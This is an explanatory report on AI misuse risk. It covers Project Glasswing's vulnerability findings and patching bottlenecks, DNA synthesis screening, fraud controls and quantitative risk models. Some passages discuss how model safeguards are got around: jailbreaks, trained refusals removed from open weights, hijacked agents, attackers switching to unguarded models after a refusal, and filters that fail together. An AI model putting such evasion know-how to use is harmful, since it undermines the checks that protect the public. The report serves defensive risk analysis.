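Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, most of the organisations found hundreds of serious flaws each in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

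The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Mozilla's results are some evidence against his first point, though Anthropic doesn't report whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times. His second point is harder to answer because companies often fix their own software quietly.

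In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. Ten weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The newer members therefore had much less time than Anthropic expected.

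### Finding, fixing and installing

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. For volunteer-run software, the slowest step measured so far is checking and fixing those flaws. For hospitals and power companies, the slowest step is probably installing the fixes.

The best figures come from Anthropic's search of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The table shows the totals from Anthropic's public dashboard on 2 November 2026, as reported in *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

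| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched after the report | 629 |

Many maintainers of open-source programs are volunteers. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, so not every reported flaw had an outside review. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws.

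VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, and calls the result a "staggering failure". But the larger number counts every suspected flaw before it is checked, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), and the smaller one leaves out many patches. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws. Even on the more favourable figures, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no patch.

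Some of those flaws may not urgently need a fix. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as real, but that includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and were still undecided on nine.

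Maintainers spend time on every report, including the wrong ones. Górny (2026), a volunteer who packages software for Gentoo Linux, explains in *The next circle of security hell* that maintainers have to judge how important each report is and check that the suggested fix doesn't break something else. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Organisations with paid staff can repair their own code much faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) contrasts that total with the 629 open-source patches. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since an internal "issue" may be trivial. Still, Anthropic can order its own engineers to fix something, while it can only ask volunteers. The company has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits can help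 maintainers draft patches, but somebody still has to check the patches.

A finished fix may also fail to reach users. In Bressers' *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), Nisimi describes "backport gaps", where developers have repaired the version they are working on but not the released version that people use. Before installing a repaired version, a hospital may need to test it with medical equipment and find a time when staff can do without the system. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017. Two months later, WannaCry disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts, where many computers still lacked the update.

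### Faster patching

Software makers traditionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic reasons that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy no longer protects users for months. It will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

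The change puts pressure on makers, but it also gives users less time to install patches. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45. Attackers may not need to wait for those details, because agents can already work backwards from a published fix to the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that open-source projects need to release their fixes faster. Multi-factor login, careful default settings and detailed logs are especially useful to an organisation that updates slowly, because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

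### Proving that software is safe

Patching removes known flaws. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program can't fail in a specified way, and a computer checks every step of the proof. It used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many programs share. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing shows only that the inputs it tried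 were harmless. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library can't make a memory error, which attackers commonly exploit, on any input up to a set size. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that people can rely on AI-written proofs because a small, separate program checks each one and rejects any that are invalid. The AI's mistakes therefore waste time but don't create false confidence.

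A proof still covers only the property that somebody chose to state. The library might fail on larger inputs, or in a program that uses it differently from the test programs. A proof about memory errors also doesn't stop a thief with a stolen password. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the verification company Galois, expresses the hope that proofs will eventually replace the race to patch. With 123 libraries verified, that is a distant prospect. Users also have to install the verified version, and for a hospital, installation is the slowest step.

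### Screening DNA orders

Many biological attacks require DNA made to order. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Screening works the same way whether the design came from a hosted model, a stolen one or a textbook. The supplier compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

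On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, replacing a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers' own declarations. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
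- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised.
- NIST must set the standards and test suppliers and screening programs by playing the part of an attacker.

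A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. This gives universities a strong reason to comply, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, and two bills in Congress would require it. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the change real progress but points out that NIST has much to do quickly and no assured funding.

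European rules are at an earlier stage. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers.

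The screening programs themselves perform fairly well in tests. In 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that updated programs flagged about 97% of the AI-designed variants that were most likely to work as dangerous proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four updated programs, using short pieces of DNA. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length the new American requirement covers, and upgrades improved the other two.

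These results are weak evidence of how many suppliers use such programs properly. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has set targets for 2030 that more than 80% of companies supplying DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Coverage is presumably lower now. Customer checks are also weak against a state laboratory with a secret programme, as is trusted access to AI models.

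Google DeepMind has built a prototype called SynthID Bio. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that it puts a hidden mark in proteins that an AI tool designs, without impairing how they work. A supplier could use the mark to trace a design to the tool that made it. A missing mark wouldn't mean that an order was safe, because somebody could run their own copy of a tool that doesn't add the mark.

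### Limiting an epidemic

If prevention fails, the damage depends on how quickly people notice the disease and how well they can avoid catching it. If cases double every four days, health officials who detect the outbreak 12 days earlier face one-eighth as many cases. Laboratories can sometimes detect a pathogen's genetic material in sewage before many people have seen a doctor. Most of these tests detect only known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar one, but it costs more and the results are harder to interpret.

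Detection helps only if somebody acts on it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and examines how they failed. The title refers to the idea that a country can discourage an attack by being able to withstand it. That might influence a government weighing the risks of using a biological weapon, but it would probably have had less effect on Aum Shinrikyo, which badly misjudged what its own weapons could do.

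Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. The filter in an N95 respirator stops at least 95% of the particles used to test it, and a respirator that fits closely filters airborne particles regardless of which virus they carry. Hospitals ran short of respirators in early 2020, so they have to be stockpiled before an outbreak. Respirators give little protection against a disease that spreads through food or insect bites.

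Vaccines can give more lasting protection but arrive later. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of cutting this to 100 days. Even if they met it, people would need other protection for more than three months, and factories would then have to make billions of doses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards DNA screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so the spending could be worthwhile even if nobody attempts an attack.

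### Payment controls and takedowns

A fraudster needs to move the victim's money, and a bank can interrupt the payment whether a person or an agent wrote the messages. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. During the delay, the victim may talk to a relative or realise that the fraudster's story doesn't make sense.

A simpler check is for an employee to call the person who supposedly requested a payment, using a number already on file, before sending the money. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. A call to the finance chief's usual number might have exposed the fraud. Defenders can also use AI. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a $1.5 million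 transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is only one case, and Anthropic doesn't explain what revealed the fraud.

Both measures suit large, unusual payments, though someone who believes they are in love may still confirm the transfer when the bank calls. They are less suited to the in-app coins sold by the studio behind the AI-run dating apps, because a bank could hardly delay every small purchase. App stores and card companies would be more likely to spot a pattern of complaints across all the studio's apps.

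Requiring proof of identity could reduce the number of fake profiles and anonymous advertisers. But criminals already collect verified accounts, as GTG-50020 did, and a check at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later. Compulsory identification on social media would also endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those behind the Iranian opposition accounts that a security unit used Claude to pick out.

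Platforms and web hosts can remove a whole propaganda network at once. AI makes it easy to refill a fake news site with articles, but it doesn't restore the site's audience. Takedowns rarely end a well-funded campaign. In September 2024 the US government seized 32 web domains from Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated real news sites, and the operation carried on with new ones. Social media companies also can't stop propaganda on a local radio station, like the one in the Central African Republic.

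### Sharing threat information

An AI company that catches an attacker often has information that would help the next target. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's member companies signed in March 2025. Under it, they exchange information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), about people who try to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and about dangerous new abilities.

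The agreement covers six companies, but not SpaceXAI, whose Grok was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, or the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that companies also need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export laws allow them to share, and on when information they give the government could become public. He would rather build on existing channels than create new ones, and wants to use them for a few important warnings instead of large amounts of technical data.

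A malware signature may soon be useless against a group like GTG-20006, but a warning that a particular ministry is on the group's target list would stay useful for longer. When attackers run a downloaded model, the first evidence has to come from victims, cloud companies or DNA suppliers. The new American screening policy helps by requiring reports of suspicious DNA orders to go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

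### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Anthropic argues that if defenders get each new model first, they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a similar model, and it hopes this will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a new model can find 80. If the program's makers fix all 80, an attacker who later gets an equally good model will find little, because similar models tend to find similar flaws. But by November, open-source maintainers had fixed only one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If the program's makers did the same, about 70 of the 80 flaws would remain for the attacker to find.

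The Firefox results show that a well-funded software maker can use the head start. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The fixes may have come in time, or attackers may just have had easier targets.

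Even the most carefully maintained software still has many flaws left to find. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) reports that an unreleased model built five attack chains, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, although defenders had by then spent six months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview. Each stronger model may therefore expose flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders need to find them before attackers do. Verified software would help, because a proof that holds today will still hold when a better model arrives.

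The argument that attackers will benefit more than defenders starts with organisations that can't keep up. Meserole warns that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, and that this will probably change as agents do more of the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already seen at least part of this change. AI-driven attacks rose markedly in autumn 2026, and they exploited familiar weaknesses. A partner programme that finds new flaws doesn't help a hospital that hasn't fixed the old ones.

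Schools have a similar problem, and many of their weaknesses aren't software flaws. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to take records on tens of millions of students from PowerSchool, which stores data for thousands of schools. PowerSchool could have prevented this by requiring a second login check on the account, but no school could have prevented it by installing updates.

On the evidence so far, AI probably favours defence where a capable maker can fix its software and update every copy automatically, as browser makers largely do, and attack where the fix depends on an unpaid maintainer or an overworked hospital technician. Suppliers could reduce that dependence by doing more of the work, for example by running the software themselves and switching on multi-factor login for every customer. A small school would then be about as safe as its supplier, but one failure at the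 supplier would expose thousands of schools at once. Biological defence can't benefit in the same way, because vaccines take much longer to deliver than software updates.

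## Matching mitigations to routes and estimating the risk that remains

The table rates the main mitigations against six ways of getting control of a capable agent. "Strong" means the measure should stop most attackers who take that route, "partial" means it stops some or slows them down, and "none" means it makes little or no difference. Nobody has measured these effects directly, so the ratings are judgements based on how each measure works and on the evidence available in late 2026.

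| Mitigation | Own account | Stolen key | Hijacked agent | Open weights | Stolen weights | Insider | Reasons for the less obvious ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and vetting | Partial | None | None | None | None | Partial | A front company may pass. A stolen key's owner already has. |
| Trained refusals | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial | Anyone with the weights can train refusals away. |
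| Provider's classifiers and monitoring | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial | Strong only at the best-protected companies. A thief can switch keys, a hijacked agent can seem to be doing office work, and staff may have unfiltered versions. |
| Short-lived, limited keys | None | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | They hurt resellers more than an intruder who needs little computing. |
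| Least privilege and isolation for agents | None | None | Strong | None | Partial | Partial | Attackers won't restrict their own agents, but AI companies can restrict theirs. |
| Filtering training data | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | It suits biology better than hacking. A hijacker wants the agent's access, not its knowledge. |
| Delaying or withholding open release | None | None | None | Partial | None | None | It works only until another developer releases a similar model. |
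| Securing the weights | None | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | It should stop most criminals but not the most capable states. Insiders can misuse a model without copying it. |
| Two-person approval, independent logs | None | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | Good against one employee, poor against a company's leaders. |
| Patching, DNA screening, payment checks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | They work on every route, but many organisations patch slowly and screening has gaps. |

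Defenders have the fewest options with open weights, since filtering and delay help only before release. Someone who copies a hosted model by distillation must get past the measures in the first column while collecting the model's answers, but is then in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open-weight model.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, compares five threats from open-weight models with four kinds of control: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. No single kind covers all five threats. Liability, for instance, gives a company that sells an altered model a reason to be careful, but it does little to deter an attacker who sells nothing. Gomes puts most hope in controls built into AI chips, which could record training runs or limit large unapproved workloads. Chips already in use without these controls would remain a problem for years.

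### Expected harm

The remaining risk also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Anterola and colleagues combine these into expected harm, the average damage in a year. For each pathway, meaning one type of attacker using one method:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. The harm that AI adds is the total over all pathways with AI, minus the total without it:

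added harm = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI) − Σ (N_0 × P_0 × h_0)

For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would lead to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% would succeed, adding $12 billion. The $12 billion counts only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

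An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of getting through that stage for attackers who have got through all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues illustrate this with an attack on a company's network that has seven uncertain stages. The chances for the individual stages range from 50% to 90%, but their product, the chance of getting through all seven, is only 8.4%.

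Their $12 billion estimate instead uses the 60% from Mythos Preview's results on the UK's 32-step practice network. The two numbers are supposed to measure the same thing, and Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap between them as an open question. The practice network leaves out the initial break-in, but removing that stage from the calculation raises the product only to about 14%. The lack of defenders on the network may explain more of the difference.

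Having alternative ways through a stage raises an attacker's chance of success. If an intruder can get in by phishing (40%) or through a software flaw (30%), and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%. A company that stopped all phishing would still face a 30% chance of intrusion. Anterola and colleagues warn that a biological attacker may also have more than one way through some stages, so simply multiplying probabilities across stages would understate the risk.

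Access to the AI system is a separate factor in the risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits the chance that a criminal group succeeds in making malware with AI into the chance that the group gets hold of the AI's abilities and the chance that it then succeeds. Account bans and weight security lower the chance of access, while patching lowers the chance of success once the group has access.

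### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues' study was a pilot by SaferAI for a larger project. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of making working malware without AI, and asked what the chance would be with help from a model that could solve certain hacking puzzles. The experts' estimates averaged 30 to 35% for the models of the time, and ranged from 40 to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles in the set. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the task.

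SaferAI then modelled nine complete types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Build a model of each from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world without useful AI.
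4. Choose benchmarks that give evidence about the relevant AI abilities.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated only the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone could require 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for anything implausible.

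In seven of the nine modelled scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm, most of all for phishing by amateurs. But the effect did not vary consistently with attackers' skill, so the results don't support the view that AI mainly helps beginners or that it mainly helps experts. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, while in others it raised the chance of success or the damage.

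Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, where small drops in several factors multiplied into a large overall drop. Claude attributed the drops to the AI tools of the time getting in skilled operators' way. However, it also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

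Eight of the nine results rely on Claude's estimates alone and may be too low. In the one scenario that experts also estimated, Claude's probabilities were close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply through the model, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. The finding about skill also rests mostly on this one AI model's guesses.

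The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so they can't estimate what better safeguards would achieve. They also leave out how defenders would respond. Expected harm is significantly higher in a second set of estimates, which assumes an AI system that can solve every task on the benchmarks. That scenario is no longer remote, since by July 2026 leading AI models were solving about 93% of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks.

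### How much each form of release exposes

Anterola and colleagues do account for access, by giving each form of release a multiplier that compares attackers' exposure to a model under that release with their exposure under ordinary public access. The last column of the table applies these multipliers to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

| Form of release | Exposure multiplier | Added harm a year |
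|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier is the product of four factors, plus an allowance for leaks. The factors are how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often they escape detection. For trusted access, the result depends heavily on the attacker. About 1% of amateurs are assumed to get through the checks, compared with nearly all state groups, which would use front companies, insiders or compromised accounts.

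To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access allows. On these figures, trusted access would meet the target, but safety filters alone would miss it by a wide margin.

However, the inputs are mostly initial assumptions made by Anterola and colleagues, who give no source for the multipliers and describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test companies against. An auditor would need to know how often false identities pass, jailbreaks work and thieves take over accounts. The 1.5% also depends on an outside estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The limit on exposure would be about 7% at the bottom of that range and about 0.7% at the top.

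The $67.9 billion is also a poor measure of the harm from the newest abilities, because about 73% of it comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, which don't require a model that can take over a network by itself. By the same method, a model that never completed the 32-step attack would still add $49.9 billion, and its exposure limit would be 2% instead of 1.5%. The estimate doesn't subtract any harm that defenders prevent by using AI. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from these common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

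The multiplier for safety filters is hard to judge. FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models, which suggests that these models' filters might stop far more than half of attempts to write exploits. The filters would probably stop much less phishing and email fraud, which make up most of the estimated harm, because each request can look ordinary.

Because of these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards as soon as a model completes the 32-step attack at all within a fixed computing budget, rather than basing the trigger on the dollar figures. Auditors could test for this, though several models had already met the condition by late 2026.

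### What the law counts as catastrophic

The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The harm must come from a single incident, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. It must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

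Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists exclusions, including risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. These have some of the same effect as a marginal risk test, since a developer isn't responsible for danger that would exist without its model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anterola and colleagues give its thresholds as the same 50 people and $1 billion. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce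 rules. The largest developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, according to Davis Polk, and developers will also have to report safety incidents.

Most of the estimated $67.9 billion a year comes from very large numbers of small crimes, but the legal threshold applies to single disasters, so the total doesn't show that a model has crossed it. A million frauds of $10,000 each would cost $10 billion and might never meet the threshold. NotPetya, which also cost about $10 billion, was much closer to what the laws cover, though courts might disagree about how much of the lost business was property damage.

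For biological weapons, the legal threshold is much lower than the scale of harm companies have in mind. An attack that killed 51 people would meet it, whereas Anthropic has described its higher threshold in terms of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A company could correctly conclude that its model falls short of its own highest threshold when the model still poses a catastrophic risk under the law.

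Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, not for exceeding a risk limit that applies to every company. The dollar figure and the number of deaths therefore do not act as such limits.

### When blocked attackers switch to another model

A multiplier for one model also leaves out what attackers do when they can't use it. Suppose 100 groups each have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack with a hosted model (all numbers here are invented). Without safeguards, ten would succeed on average. Safeguards that stop 99 of the groups from using the model leave one group with a 10% chance, so the expected number of successes seems to fall to 0.1.

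If half of the 99 blocked groups switch to a weaker open model that gives them a 6% chance of success, they add 49.5 × 0.06, or about three, successful attacks, which brings the total to about 3.1. The safeguards still prevent about seven successful attacks, but they reduce the risk by 69% instead of 99%. If every blocked group switched, about six attacks would succeed.

Improving the hosted safeguards further would achieve very little. Stopping 99.9 groups on average instead of 99 would lower the total only from 3.07 to 3.01, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the open model. This is a reason to spend any additional money on defences that work whether attackers use a hosted or an open model.

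Nobody knows how many real attackers would switch. Gomes argues that restrictions often move people to places where nobody can monitor them. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools, and a smuggling network that US prosecutors accused of diverting restricted AI chips worth at least $160 million. Both examples support his general point, but office workers and chip buyers are weak evidence for how ransom gangs would behave. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Cisco's logs, who changed to a model without safeguards after a refusal, is more relevant but is only one case.

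Switching also takes some skill. A novice who has learned to use one company's app may give up when the company closes the account, while a group that already directs its agents with separate software can connect another model in minutes. Switching therefore probably weakens safeguards most against capable attackers. Gomes suggests giving legitimate users an approved alternative when access is restricted, which would keep researchers on monitored systems, though he accepts that people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

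### When layers fail together

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. This multiplication is wrong if the filters share a weakness. The correct formula is:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

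If 10% of attacks get past the first filter and 60% of those also get past the second, then 6% get through. If all of them get past the second, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. This could easily happen when a company trains its model's refusals and its classifier on the same collection of known jailbreaks, because neither would have been trained on a new kind of jailbreak.

Ordinary security measures can also fail together. A hospital may count its login controls and its backups as two layers, but a thief with the chief administrator's password might defeat both. To measure what a second layer adds, testers should try it on the attacks that got past the first, because its average score on all attacks can be misleading. Layers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. For example, a jailbreak that gets past a classifier does not affect a DNA supplier's screening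 program.

A safeguard failure can also let many attackers through at once. Safeguards that stop 99% of groups over a year might let one group in 100 through at random, or they might stop everyone until somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and then stop nobody for a few days. The expected number of attacks could be the same, but in the second case many could come in the same week, which would make it harder for hospitals and investigators to cope.

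Shared causes also affect the attacker's side of the calculation. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance at each. About 59% of the skilled groups would pass all five stages and almost none of the unskilled ones would, so about 30% of all groups would succeed. Multiplying the average chance at each stage, which is 50%, across the five stages would give only about 3%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. They point out that AI abilities tend to improve together, since a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

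Modelling all these connections is difficult. A risk model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Experts would have to estimate each connection, and the uncertainty in their estimates could outweigh the gain in realism.

### How experts rank the risk

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask experts to estimate it directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts compared 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to environmental harm. One was people using AI to carry out cyberattacks, develop or use weapons, or cause mass harm in other ways.

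That category tied for the highest average severity, and 26.8% of the experts put it among their top three concerns, more than any other. On average, they gave it a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations took no further measures. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equally serious loss of something like democracy. With "pragmatic" mitigations, they put the chance at 12%, a reduction of less than half.

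Saeri and colleagues say that figures like the 21% summarise what the panel believes and are not calibrated frequencies. They deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. They may also have imagined different routes to catastrophe. An expert who added up many small frauds could easily reach $100 billion, since Anterola and colleagues' estimate for one model with public access would pass that in two years. An expert who imagined a single attack would need one ten times as costly as NotPetya. The category also includes autonomous weapons, which states may use openly.

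The ranking is more useful than the percentages because the experts applied the same scale to every risk. It suggests that misuse deserves a large share of attention, but it can't help a company choose between better classifiers and better key management.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Jackson and colleagues' paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and several of its authors work at SaferAI, so its list of weaknesses comes partly from people who build AI risk models. The most basic weakness is that there are no outcomes to check the models against. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have never happened. Anterola and colleagues therefore gave no figure for biological attacks. They found no reliable way to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of completing the whole chain or the damage.

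A detailed risk model can also create a false sense of accuracy. If experts are guessing at ten inputs, a result such as $67.9 billion looks far more certain than it is. Most models describe one fixed attack on one fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders react to each other, sometimes within hours. These models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so their totals may be too low. When an AI model supplies the estimates, the assessment relies partly on a system much like the one being assessed.

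SaferAI replies that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which a purely qualitative assessment doesn't allow. If a company says only that a risk is "acceptable", a critic can't tell which assumptions about attempts, success or harm to dispute. SaferAI's numbers show, for example, that its human experts and Claude disagreed mostly about quantities and much less about probabilities.

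Jackson and colleagues add that models can disagree about the amount of harm and still agree about which measure would reduce it most. In the earlier example of 100 groups, suppose a government can pay either to improve hosted safeguards, so that they stop 99.9 groups instead of 99, or to help hospitals patch their software, which would halve every group's chance of success. Patching prevents more attacks if more than about 1.3% of the blocked groups switch to the open model. The government could therefore choose patching without knowing whether the true share was 10% or 80%, though its forecast of the number of attacks might be badly wrong.

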